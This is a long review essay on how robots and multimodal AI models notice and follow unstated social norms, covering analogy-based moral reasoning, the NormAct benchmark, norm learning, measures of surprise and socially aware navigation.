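The check rejects the silent approach, but it doesn't produce the warning. A function in the pseudo-code returns the next modified script, and Sarathy and colleagues don't explain how it works. A designer may have given the robot a list of repairs to try, including "alert the person". If so, much of the robot's polite behavior came from the designer.

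The stored cases could in principle suggest the repair. The person with the saucepan warns the people nearby, but the silent plan has no matching step. SME can project that step onto the plan as a candidate inference that the robot warns the person. Sarathy and colleagues mention that candidate inferences may include an action for the robot to take, but they do not say that the warning arose this way.

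This would require the robot to look at the right case. The saucepan case had the lowest score of the three, and the closest acceptable case was the one with the flowers. A robot that copied the person giving flowers might carry something harmless instead of a knife, and the tomato would stay uncut.

Repeated modification can also make a plan pass without removing what people object to, because the robot changes its script only until the closest case is acceptable. If the robot picked up a bunch of flowers in its other hand, the plan would resemble the flowers case more closely, and the difference to make up is only 0.018. But the robot would still be behind the person with a knife it hadn't announced. One safeguard would be to allow only changes to something the plan shares with the unacceptable case, such as the robot's silence.

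### Solving written dilemmas by analogy

SME had been used for moral questions before. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a program that answers dilemmas from psychology experiments. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People tend not to redirect the convoy.

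MoralDM has two parts that work in parallel. The rule-based part checks whether the dilemma involves a sacred value, meaning one that people refuse to trade against anything, such as not causing a death. If not, it picks the option with the best total outcome. If so, it picks the option that respects the value, unless the outcomes differ enormously. The analogical part compares the dilemma with every one the program has already solved, ignores weak matches, and picks the option with the most support among the remaining cases. When the two parts disagree, MoralDM uses the rule-based part's choice.

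MoralDM counts two outcomes A and B as close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), where k lies between 0 and 1 and rises when a sacred value is involved. Dehghani and colleagues assign the convoy options values of 900 and −900, set k to 1, and report that the two are close. Under their formula they are not, since the difference is 1,800 and the right-hand side is 900. The program may have ignored the minus sign, in which case the values would be equal and k would make no difference. The discrepancy also affects the analogies, because MoralDM uses a stored case only if its outcomes are related in the same way as those of the new case.

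In a test on twelve dilemmas, MoralDM gave the same answer as most people in eight using rules alone and in eleven using analogy alone. The rules could not handle a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for example, because none of them said that Israelis might treat land as sacred. Analogy filled such gaps by drawing on similar cases, such as one about saving a nature preserve. The kitchen robot needs the same ability to apply what it knows about a bat to a knife, without a rule about either.

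In another, less encouraging experiment, Dehghani and colleagues gave the analogical part of the program between one and seven solved dilemmas and tested it on the rest of a set of eight. With more cases, it answered more dilemmas correctly and left fewer unanswered. But bad analogies still led it to the wrong answer on 18 to 25 per cent of the dilemmas, with no significant change as cases were added. That error rate would matter in a robot that treated a wrong answer as permission to act.

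Unlike MoralDM, the kitchen check has no minimum score for a match. It uses the best match, however poor, so a robot whose only three memories are about bats, flowers and saucepans would use one of them to judge how to bathe a baby. A minimum score would let the robot recognize that it has no relevant experience and ask someone.

MoralDM's voting would not help in the kitchen, though. Two of the three stored cases are acceptable, so if all three passed the threshold, the silent approach would be approved by two votes to one. Voting works only if the memory contains a fair sample of good and bad conduct, and a robot that mostly watches well-behaved people will have few examples of bad conduct.

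### From single cases to general patterns

Comparing each new situation with every case in memory becomes too slow as the memory grows. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, therefore had MoralDM start with a rough search. The program counts how often various terms occur in each case, finds up to three cases whose counts are similar to the new situation's, and runs SME only on those.

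A search of this kind is quick but easily misled by surface features. Blass and Forbus illustrate this with two dilemmas from an earlier psychology experiment, both about a bomb in a restaurant that will kill nine guests. In one, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can throw one person onto the bomb. Most people accept the first action and reject the second, although the numbers are the same. One explanation is the principle of double effect, under which harm can be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. A search that compares vocabulary would rate the two dilemmas as almost identical.

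Blass and Forbus's remedy was to merge similar cases into a generalization. For each fact, the program records the share of the merged cases in which it holds, and disregards facts that hold in only a few. Details such as bombs and trolleys drop out, and the relation between the harm and the rescue remains. A kitchen robot could likewise merge its memories of people calling out as they carried hot pans, knives and heavy trays. It would be left with something close to a norm of warning people when carrying something dangerous behind them.

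The test used eight dilemmas, made up of four pairs of easily confused cases. For each dilemma, the program learned from every possible selection of the other seven. Searching the generalizations worked as well as comparing the dilemma with every stored case, and it worked better than searching the single cases once the program had five or more. With all seven, it answered every dilemma correctly.

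The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Before the comparison began, hand-written rules had determined whether each harm was a means or a side effect, and the correct answers depended on that distinction. The program also rejected any match whose implications contradicted facts it already had, so in this test it could only answer correctly or find no answer. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary because all eight dilemmas concerned a single principle.

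They did make the test harder in one respect, by leaving out their other dilemmas from psychology experiments. The right answer to those was always to do nothing, so a program could score well by chance. If the twelve dilemmas in the earlier MoralDM test had the same bias, getting eleven right shows little about moral judgment.

Rejecting false matches would cause trouble in the kitchen. The bat case implies that the robot is going to strike the person, but the robot's script contains no blow. The robot would therefore discard the bat case and turn to the flowers case, which is acceptable. Even if it also discarded that case, because a knife for a tomato is not a treat, it would still have lost its reason to object.

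Sarathy and colleagues say that a robot must check whether each candidate inference can be true in the current situation, but they don't apply this to their three cases. To judge how its behaviour looks, the robot would have to check whether the inference could be true given what the other person knows. She hasn't seen the script, so as far as she knows, a blow is possible. The robot can discard the bat case only after it has given her enough information to discard it too, which the warning does.

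More recent work on SME has reduced the need for hand-written descriptions. Gentner and Forbus report that over the past two decades most of its input has come from other programs, including systems that interpret language, sketches and video. They also argue that learning by analogy needs less data than deep learning, and that people can inspect the resulting cases. A robot could name the case that led it to reject a plan, and a person who found the comparison silly could correct it.

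### Overtaking a cyclist

Sarathy and colleagues did not work out their method for a car, so what follows is only an illustration. Suppose a self-driving car is catching up with a cyclist on a narrow road and plans to pass in its own lane without slowing down. Its memory might contain these cases:

- A driver squeezes past a cyclist at speed, and the cyclist swerves into the kerb (unacceptable).
- A driver sounds the horn right behind a horse and rider, and the horse bolts (unacceptable).
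- A driver stays behind a tractor until the other lane is clear, then passes with plenty of room (acceptable).
- A runner on a shared path calls out before overtaking a walker (acceptable).

The plan most resembles the case in which the driver squeezes past, so the car has to change the plan. If it copied the runner, it would give a warning, most obviously with its horn. Structure mapping would pair the horn with the runner's call because both alert the person in front. But a horn a few metres behind a cyclist may well frighten him or sound like an order to get out of the way. The car would detect this problem if it compared the modified plan with its memory again and the horse case came out closer than the runner case.

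An indicator shows the drivers behind what the car is about to do, but the cyclist is facing away and can't see it. Slowing down early and moving well over may help him more than any signal, because he then needs less warning. The car would get this change from the tractor case if it treated the extra room as the part worth copying.

The time a car has to check its plan depends on the speeds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour gains about 8.3 metres per second on a cyclist riding at 20. If it detects him 60 metres ahead, it will draw level in about 7 seconds. If it must start to move out when it is 25 metres behind him, it has about 4 seconds to compare its plan with known situations, change it and compare again. It can always get more time by slowing to the cyclist's speed and staying well back.

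The comparison should fit into that time. In the moral dilemmas that Forbus and colleagues measured, descriptions averaged about 61 items, so even pairing every item with every other would produce fewer than 4,000 pairs. In the worst case, the work grows as n² log n, where n is the number of items, so a description twice as long takes a little over four times the work. A busy street with dozens of road users, a large memory and a plan that changes several times a second would be much more demanding.

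A robot can save time by doing most of its reasoning beforehand. In *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) argues that when a situation demands an immediate response, moral judgments must already exist as rules that a familiar pattern can trigger. Slower reflection, including discussion among people, can then revise the rules. A car could merge its overtaking cases into general patterns while it is parked and only match those patterns on the road. It would lose some flexibility, since it would still have only a few seconds to reason about a situation that fits no pattern.

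Distance is harder to handle than time. SME compares statements such as "the car passes close to the cyclist", so another part of the software has to decide whether 1.2 metres is close. That decision largely determines whether the plan resembles squeezing past a cyclist or giving a tractor plenty of room. The designers would in effect be writing a rule about passing distance, which using cases was meant to avoid.

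Somebody must also label the cases as acceptable or unacceptable, and a driver in a hurry may not agree with a cyclist. In the supplementary material to their paper, Blass and Forbus stress that machines should decide according to their owners' norms, unless the owners are criminals or psychopaths. On the road, the owner's norms would then determine how the car treats cyclists, and even a law-abiding owner may think that half a metre of space is enough.

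The comparison also depends on which facts the car includes in its description, so the car must first identify the ones that matter. If it leaves out that the cyclist has not looked round, or that a parked van is about to force him into the middle of the lane, it may match the plan to a case of harmless overtaking.

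## Noticing that an unstated norm applies

To follow a norm that nobody has mentioned, a robot must pick out the facts that matter. It must also know the norm, notice that it applies, and change its plan accordingly.

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes someone whose phone rings in a library. He whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside, which requires knowing the rule, noticing that it applies and acting on it. Someone engrossed in a book may know the rule just as well but answer at full volume because she has forgotten where she is. A third person may remember where he is and still talk at his desk because the caller is his boss. All three would give the same answer if asked whether people may take calls in a library, so a quiz about norms could not tell them apart.

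### Reaching the goal and missing the norm

*NormAct* tests whether a model follows norms when it acts, rather than whether it can state them, and scores goals and norms separately. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the model gets a first-person picture and an ordinary goal, such as going to a rubbish bin across the road. It can reach the goal while following the relevant norm, here by using the zebra crossing, or while breaking it. The instruction doesn't mention the norm, but the picture contains evidence that it applies. The model replies with a sequence of actions such as "move to object", "speak to" or "knock on door", and the simulator carries them out.

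The team tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. Each model attempted every scene with no cue, with a broad cue ("Please follow traffic rules") and with the specific rule (use the crosswalk).

Without a cue, the models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent, and they did both in 20.3 per cent. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was reaching the goal while breaking the norm. The broad cue raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and the specific rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. Even when given the specific rule, the models reached the goal and followed the norm in only 50.6 per cent of trials.

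The three models seem to have had much the same difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro kept the norm in 21.6, 43.5 and 70.4 per cent of trials under the three conditions. Judging by the overall figures, the other two averaged about 26, 44 and 60 per cent. Gemini was the best of the three at reaching goals without a cue, but this did not make it better at keeping norms.

The tasks differed far more than the models did. The table gives percentages for all three models together.

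| Task | Norm kept, no cue | Norm kept, broad cue | Norm kept, rule stated | Goal and norm, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Not interrupting | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 42.7 |
| Giving way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Approaching before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Turning off a tap | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 38.7 |
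| Returning a shared object | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 47.3 |
| Respecting belongings | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Putting an elderly person first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

The models seem to have failed to give way purely because they didn't notice that the norm applied, since a vague reminder to be considerate nearly fixed the problem. Stating the rule for crossing roads hardly helped, so there the models must have failed to turn the rule into a route. The list of actions may be partly to blame, because a model can only name destinations and has to name the crossing as one first.

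The rule against interrupting made the models much more polite, but they were both polite and successful less often (42.7 per cent, down from 56.0 per cent without a cue). In half of the trials with the rule, the model followed the norm but failed at the task, which was to ask somebody for directions. Presumably it often asked nobody, although the scene included a person who was free to talk. A robot in this situation needs to change its plan rather than just delete the offending step. Ribino and Lodato, at the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, take this approach with robots that add actions that social norms call for to a plan and remove undesirable ones.

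The two scores of zero are for putting the mop back and washing the bowl, both of which should happen after the model has done what it was told to do. The scene ends when the model decides the task is complete, so a model that might have tidied up later gets the same score as one that would have left the mop on the floor.

### Where the failure lies

To find out what the models lacked, the team gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help with the same scenes. One was a short, human-written description of the relevant evidence that did not state the norm. For the road scene, it said that a marked crossing was visible between the robot and its destination. Another was a set of five general norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations.

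| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Broad cue | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Description of the evidence | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |

The description worked almost as well as the rule itself. It didn't state the norm, so the model must already have learned the norm that applied in most of these scenes. The model also had the picture from the start, so the description helped by picking out which details mattered. Much of the failure was therefore in the second ability, noticing.

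The evidence for this is good, but the numbers may be inflated because the people who wrote the scene descriptions knew which norm each scene was testing. Some descriptions come close to giving the norm away. The private room description tells the model to consider whether it should enter even though the bedroom door is open, and the drink description says that the drink seems to belong to someone else.

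The team also did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant. If the search mostly returned the wrong ones, the low score is weak evidence about how useful the right ones would be. A more basic problem is that the program searched by the instruction, the visible objects and the location. Even with a larger library of norms, a search for "street" and "two people" is unlikely to find the norm against interrupting unless someone has already noticed that the two people are talking to each other.

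### How far the scores can be trusted

Some of the scoring rules reward a model for doing nothing. In the task about giving way, the goal is to take a toy that another person is close to, and a model that never approaches the toy is scored as following the norm. Other rules are too strict. The stated rule for the private room forbids entering without permission, but the scoring counts any entry as a violation, so a model that got permission before entering to fetch the ball would fail.

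Fixed rules decided most outcomes, but for four tasks a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged what the planner had said to people. A human reviewer agreed with its judgments on 238 of 240 samples, though the reviewer could see which model and cue had produced each sample.

The evidence for the team's account of why the models failed is weaker. A classifier labelled 47.3 per cent of all trials without a cue as failures to infer the norm, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with the specific rule. Failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. One author checked 120 of these labels and agreed with 97, but had already seen the classifier's answers, which tends to inflate agreement. The direction of the change is plausible, since stating a rule should make it harder to overlook, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

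The scenes are also artificial and short. The simulator gives the models a second picture with every object outlined and numbered, which removes much of the difficulty of perception. A real robot would have to handle noisy sensors, clumsy hands, and people whose relationships change over time. It would also hear voices and see movement, which might make conversations easier to detect. The team ran each scene once per model and cue. It also warns that the norms it used are not culturally universal.

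### How a context brings norms to mind

People notice unstated norms with little effort. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, propose that the human norm system has four properties. People learn norms flexibly, although the norms share a general logical format. They store them in a structured way, update them continually, and activate them according to context. For instance, people who see a library think of the norm of being quiet without searching through everything else they know about good behaviour.

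Experiments support the idea, and show that people know more norms than they list when asked. Sarathy and colleagues report that 100 people had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, supposed or forbidden to do in an everyday scene. Of those asked what is allowed in a library, 84 per cent wrote "reading", but only 32 per cent wrote "using computers". Another 360 people saw the same pictures and judged actions one at a time. They accepted the seven most common answers for a scene 97.2 per cent of the time, taking about 1.1 seconds each, but accepted actions from other scenes' lists only 66.1 per cent of the time.

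So people, too, recognize many norms that they don't mention unprompted. The comparison with NormAct is limited, because people who forget to type "using computers" would hardly be surprised to see someone doing it, whereas the models broke the norms they had overlooked.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, found that people recognize what they are supposed to do in a scene considerably faster than what they are forbidden to do. Prohibitions were also less tied to one place, with 46 per cent of the most common ones appearing in only one of eight scenes, compared with 87.5 per cent of prescriptions. They conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because people will think of them immediately and expect the robot to follow them.

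Which norm applies can depend on what people are doing as well as where they are. Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, showed 54 people a picture of a kitchen with mugs in the sink and in the cabinet. When told that a man was cleaning up, 81.4 per cent said he would take a dirty mug. When told that he was cooking, 88.8 per cent said he would take a clean one. The picture was the same both times, so it could not have settled which mug was right. *SocialCoAct* (2026), which presents a conversational agent that runs on a physical humanoid robot, argues that a single video frame is likewise not enough to judge whether a response is appropriate, because that also depends on who is speaking to whom, what they have already said, and the activity under way.

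### Learning norms from people

If contexts activate norms, a robot has to learn the norms for each context. Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval like those the kitchen robot uses for affordances. The obligation to be quiet in a library might have the interval [0.9, 1], which means strong support. A ban on talking there might have [0.3, 0.6], because the evidence is thin and mixed.

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, describe how the robot updates these numbers. Each source of evidence, such as a student, a librarian or a sign, either endorses a norm, rejects it or gives no information. After each observation, the robot computes

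new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value according to the new evidence

for both ends of the interval, where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Suppose a robot knows nothing about eating in libraries, so its interval for "eating is allowed" is [0, 1], and p₂ is 0.1. It sees someone eating and takes this as an endorsement. The lower end rises to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the upper end stays at 1. Then it reads a sign that says "No food or drink". The lower end falls to 0.09 and the upper end to 0.9. The gap between the two ends narrows as evidence comes in, whether or not the evidence agrees.

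With equal weights, the sign counts no more than the person ignoring it. The method allows different weights, so a designer could trust the sign or the librarian more, but somebody has to decide how much. The test data came from the experiment in which people judged actions one at a time, answering a direct question about what was allowed. A robot that watches people in a library sees only their behaviour, including their habits.

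Asking people avoids some of this trouble. Malle, Rosen and colleagues suggest starting a robot's software with norms gathered from the community where it will work, then having it play a "norm-learning game". The software is told the context and proposes a series of actions, and a person tells it which are wrong. Later rounds would move to virtual reality, and the physical robot would start work only after doing well there. Recognizing the context from photographs, and later from video, is left to extensions of the game.

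### A robot that reads social cues

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) combined noticing and acting in one system, SONAR, and tried it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. SONAR uses three types of rule. The first is used to interpret sensor data. For example, if the other person is close, the situation is probably personal. The second adjusts how the robot behaves, so that it speaks quietly in a personal situation. The third contains obligations and prohibitions, such as not starting on a topic before greeting someone.

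Many of these rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and as "medium" to degree 0.2. This suits norms about personal space, which people rarely state as exact distances.

In the trial, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to the robot twice. It used SONAR's social rules in one conversation and a plain chatbot in the other. Participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat, told it a secret, showed interest in an object on the table and said goodbye. The robot had to notice each of these for itself and respond suitably.

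The robot greeted 24 of the 25 people correctly and always deferred to the captain. But 11 times it deferred when it shouldn't have, because its rule required only that a captain's hat be visible, and the hat was lying on the table. It responded properly to a secret in 18 cases, relying on words such as "secret" because nobody moved noticeably closer to confide in it. It did worst at noticing which object a person was interested in, starting the right conversation 13 times and an unwanted one 26 times. In each case the robot applied its rule as written, but the cue it looked for was not a reliable sign of the situation the rule was meant for.

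Participants found the robot more sociable, considerate and active with SONAR than without it. But the SONAR version also started conversations and asked questions, which the chatbot did not, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to norms. The checks added little time on average, with responses taking 1.87 seconds compared with 1.53 for the chatbot, but the delay varied much more, and some people left before the robot had said goodbye.

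One participant told the robot a secret while still wearing the hat. The rules then called for both a quiet voice, because the situation was personal, and a loud one, because the robot was addressing a captain. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad count this as a success because the robot reassured the speaker and kept to its role, though a human sailor would know which rule mattered more.

SONAR can also learn what the terms in its rules mean. The researchers switched this off for the trial and tested it only in simulation, where they report that it adapted to different societies from relatively little data. If people in a new place keep a different distance in social situations, the robot shifts its definition of a "medium" distance towards their average. So it could learn that people there stand 80 centimetres apart, but not that they take off their shoes at the door, because it cannot add fuzzy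 rules. The robot also judges for itself which situations were social, partly from the distance, so if it misreads a situation, it will learn from wrongly labelled data.

### Can a model check its own plan?

A multimodal model could in principle write a plan and then check it for broken norms. But if it overlooked the queue while planning, it may overlook it again while checking.

NormAct's results suggest that this is partly right. The broad cue doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance without adding any visual information, so in many of its failures the model had overlooked something it was able to see. Even with the cue, it still broke the norm in more than half of the scenes. Asking a model whether anyone would object to its plan might work as a similar reminder, but the broad cues named the right category of norm, such as traffic rules or saving resources, and a general question would not.

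*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) provides more direct evidence. In the study, a model interpreted encounters between people and a robot and chose the robot's next action. The researchers compared two ways for the model to check itself, self-critique, in which it reviews its own answer, and self-consistency, in which it answers several times and looks for agreement. With either method, the model handled 14 of 17 encounters correctly when the main cue was distance.

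When the model was very unsure, it chose an action that would probe what the person wanted. Self-critique, in which the model reviews its own answer, led to 11 such actions, and an expert judged 5 of them right. Self-consistency, which checks whether repeated answers agree, led to 22, of which the expert judged 10 right. The model thus probed half as often with self-critique, but its choices in these cases were no better. The numbers are small, and the expert had also helped to label the original data. Agreement between repeated answers is also weak evidence that they are right, because a model can miss the same glance every time.

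The alternative is a separate checker. NormAct includes something close to one, a small model called NormPredictor. It takes the picture and the goal and generates a short note for the planner about the evidence and the norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenes. With its notes, Gemini's compliance rose from 21.6 to 50.2 per cent, and Gemini achieved the goal while following the norm in 46.0 per cent of scenes.

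This is the best evidence here for a separate module, but it doesn't show that the separation itself helped. The team had trained NormPredictor on 1,100 generated pictures of the same eleven tasks used in the test. A fair comparison would also have Gemini write such a note for itself before planning, which the team did not try. NormPredictor also runs before the plan exists, so it cannot detect a plan that doesn't follow its note. For the running tap, it named the right norm in 72 per cent of scenes, but Gemini achieved both the goal and the norm in only 20 per cent.

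A separate checker can also make results worse. When the team hid the picture from NormPredictor, so that it had to guess the norms from the goal alone, Gemini reached the goal in only 31.6 per cent of scenes and did so while following the norms in 15.8 per cent, which is worse than with no help. Gemini could still see the picture, but NormPredictor's notes misled it.

A separate checker should therefore have good information, preferably some that the planner lacks. Abrams and colleagues' robot decides which mug a person means using a separate set of logical rules, which don't share a language model's tendencies. But the rules assume that the robot knows which mug is dirty. If its vision system gets that wrong, the planner and the checker will make the same mistake. In the kitchen, a second camera that shows whether the person has turned her back might help more than a second model using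 the first camera's images.

Most tests of multimodal models as judges are easier than the task a robot would face. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) has a model label each action in a list "should do" or "should not do". *Mind the Context* (2026) compares models' judgements with people's ratings of nine actions by a Pepper robot, such as mopping the floor or carrying warm food, in pictures of various surroundings. It averages the ratings for each picture, so an action that half the raters find fine and half find rude looks the same as one that everybody finds tolerable. Both tests tell the model which action to judge, as did the test in which people judged library behaviour one action at a time and were nearly always right.

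Trials on physical robots would be more informative, especially if the people around the robot rated its behavior. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a review, lists the Social Navigation Protocol as one of the few real-world benchmarks for robots that move among people. The protocol uses human ratings of whether the robot met social expectations. A trial of a propriety checker would also need to count false alarms, because a robot that stopped to query every harmless step would follow more norms than Gemini did, but its owner would probably switch the checker off.

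## Surprise, warning and approaching people

Once a robot detects that someone has her back turned, it can predict how much its arrival will surprise her. This requires a measure of surprise and an estimate of what she knows.

### Measuring surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an event x for an observer who gave it the probability P(x) is

S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

measured in bits. If a person thought it as likely as not that the robot would come through the door, its arrival has a surprise of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If she gave it one chance in a hundred, the surprise is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. An event that she was certain of has a surprise of zero.

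Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo, stress that surprise depends on the observer and can change for the same observer over time. In the kitchen, the robot knows its own script, so its arrival behind the woman doesn't surprise it at all. If it used its own probabilities instead of hers, it would conclude that it never surprises anyone. She is facing the sink and may give its arrival a probability of 0.01, which is 6.6 bits of surprise. If the robot says "behind you" from across the room, and she then thinks its arrival 90 per cent likely, the surprise falls to 0.15 bits. The call may surprise her too, but the knife is still several metres away when she hears it.

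The formula has a flaw. Suppose she thinks that the robot is equally likely to be in any of a hundred places in the flat. Wherever it turns up, the surprise is 6.6 bits, although she had no particular expectation for it to violate. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Residual Information, which compares what happened with the outcome the observer thought most likely:

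R(x) = log₂ (P(most likely outcome) / P(x))

With a hundred equally likely places, this is always zero. If she was 99 per cent sure that nobody was behind her and the robot is there, it is log₂ (0.99 / 0.01), again about 6.6 bits.

A surprising action need not be dangerous or wrong. Someone who is handed flowers from behind is surprised but pleased. A robot that announces it will push a person, and then does so, causes no surprise, but it has still threatened her. Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2019), in *Socially-Aware Navigation*, quote someone in a hospital whom a service robot had almost run over: "I wasn't scared... I was just mad". The robot had hit this person before, so the near miss was probably no great surprise. A check that only minimized surprise would forbid the flowers and allow the announced push, so the robot must estimate harm and look for broken norms separately.

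### Legible, predictable and explicable movement

If the person is watching, the robot's movement can serve as the warning. In 2013, the roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two ways a movement can be easy to understand. A legible movement lets an observer work out the robot's goal early in the movement. A predictable movement is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

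Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, describe legible and predictable motion in terms of a movement s and a goal g. Legible motion maximizes P(g | s), the probability of the true goal given the movement. Predictable motion maximizes P(s | g), the probability of the movement given the goal, so it least surprises someone who knows the goal.

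*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that moving predictably can conflict with making a robot's goal clear early. When a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that lie side by side, a straight path is efficient and predictable, but an observer can't tell early on which object the robot is reaching for. A path that curves away from the other object makes the goal clear sooner but is less efficient.

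As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks the robot is equally likely to want a spoon or the knife next to it. A straight start has a probability of 0.3 whichever object the robot wants, so after seeing it she still thinks each is 50 per cent likely. A start that swings wide has a probability of 0.05 if the robot wants the spoon and 0.005 if it wants the knife. Even if she already knew the robot wanted the spoon, the wide start would surprise her more than the straight one (4.3 bits compared with 1.7). But if she doesn't know, seeing the wide start lets her be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 91 per cent, sure that the robot wants the spoon.

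Explicability, which Zhang, Chakraborti and colleagues discussed in a 2017 paper on robot task planning, concerns the whole plan. A plan is explicable if it fits what the observer expects of the robot, given her beliefs about its job and abilities. If a robot carries the knife straight to the washing machine, its movement is legible because the goal is obvious, and predictable because anyone who knew the goal would expect that path. Most people would still find the plan inexplicable, but someone who knew that the robot had orders to hide the knives from a toddler might find it explicable.

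None of these properties makes an action proper, since an attacker who strides towards you with a raised bat is easy to read as well. Legible movement also needs an observer who is looking. Goyal and colleagues calculate an observer's belief about the robot's goal as

P(g | s) = exp(−C(s, g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(s, g′)/λ)

Here, C(s, g) is the cost of reaching goal g by the movement seen so far, the sum runs over all possible goals g′, and λ represents inattention. When λ is small, the observer is nearly certain that the robot's goal is the one with the lowest cost. As λ grows, all goals become equally likely from her point of view, however clearly the robot moves. A person facing away is the extreme case, so the robot has to make a sound, wait until she turns round or take a route through her field of view. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) similarly recommends that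 a robot give way or ask when its motion cannot make its intention clear.

### How motion planners avoid startling people

Many motion planners for wheeled robots divide the floor into cells, give each cell a penalty and look for the path with the lowest total. In 2007, Sisbot and colleagues published the Human-Aware Motion Planner, which adds penalties around people. According to *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), these penalties keep the robot from startling people by holding it at a safe distance and making it leave more room when it passes behind someone's back or comes out from behind a wall.

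Suppose a robot's planner gives each path a penalty of 1 per metre, plus 5 if the path passes behind the woman in the kitchen. A four-metre path behind her has a penalty of 9 and a six-metre path past her side has a penalty of 6, so the robot takes the longer one. But the penalty only discourages the robot from passing behind her. If a table blocks the way past her side, the robot will still come up behind her silently, because the planner only selects paths and can't make the robot speak.

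Designers also have to decide how large the costs should be. Neggers and colleagues had 32 people walk down a corridor 2.2 metres wide while a Pepper humanoid robot came the other way at 0.35 metres per second. It passed them at distances from 50 to 130 centimetres, and they rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each pass. The average rose from 4.12 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110, and beyond 90 centimetres an extra 10 made no significant difference. The researchers fitted this curve to the ratings, where d is the distance:

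C(d) = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

The value of σ sets how quickly comfort rises with distance. It averages about 39 centimetres over the experiment, which gives a comfort of 4.2 at 50 centimetres and 6.0 at 80. A planner could use the amount by which comfort falls below its maximum as a penalty.

People were less comfortable when the passes got closer from one trial to the next (5.64 on average) than when they got wider (6.19), although the distances were the same. Perhaps a pass at 60 centimetres feels worse after one at 70 than after one at 50, in which case comfort depends partly on what people have just got used to. But everyone had the widening passes first, so they may instead have grown tired of the robot.

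Newer planners also account for how people move and respond. Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, argue that a socially aware robot should put people's safety first, cause them little discomfort or confusion, show where it intends to go, and resolve conflicts considerately, even if this hinders its own task. Most research has addressed the first three, because the last requires the robot to understand people's intentions.

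One common conflict is the corridor dance, in which two people keep stepping to the same side. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, prevent it by giving the robot an "opinion" z, which is positive for passing on the left and negative for the right. When someone walks straight at a robot that has no preference, the opinion changes according to

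dz/dt = −dz + u tanh(αz)

where d on the right-hand side and α are fixed settings and u is the robot's attention, which increases as the person approaches. While u is below d/α, the opinion returns to zero and the robot goes straight on. Above that value, the slightest leaning grows until the robot turns firmly to one side. It doesn't need the person to cooperate, or even to know that it is there.

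### Meeting a robot head-on

The timing of a robot's movement matters a great deal to people who can see it. *Look Further* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten people met a robot in a straight corridor while an operator secretly controlled it. They generally reacted worst when it stopped in front of them. When it kept to the side from the start, some people were anxious because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. They liked it best when it started in the middle and then moved aside, though they felt less safe when it did so abruptly at two or four metres. The team therefore had the robot start to move aside at eight metres. Moving aside may reassure people because, unlike keeping to the side, it shows that the robot has noticed them.

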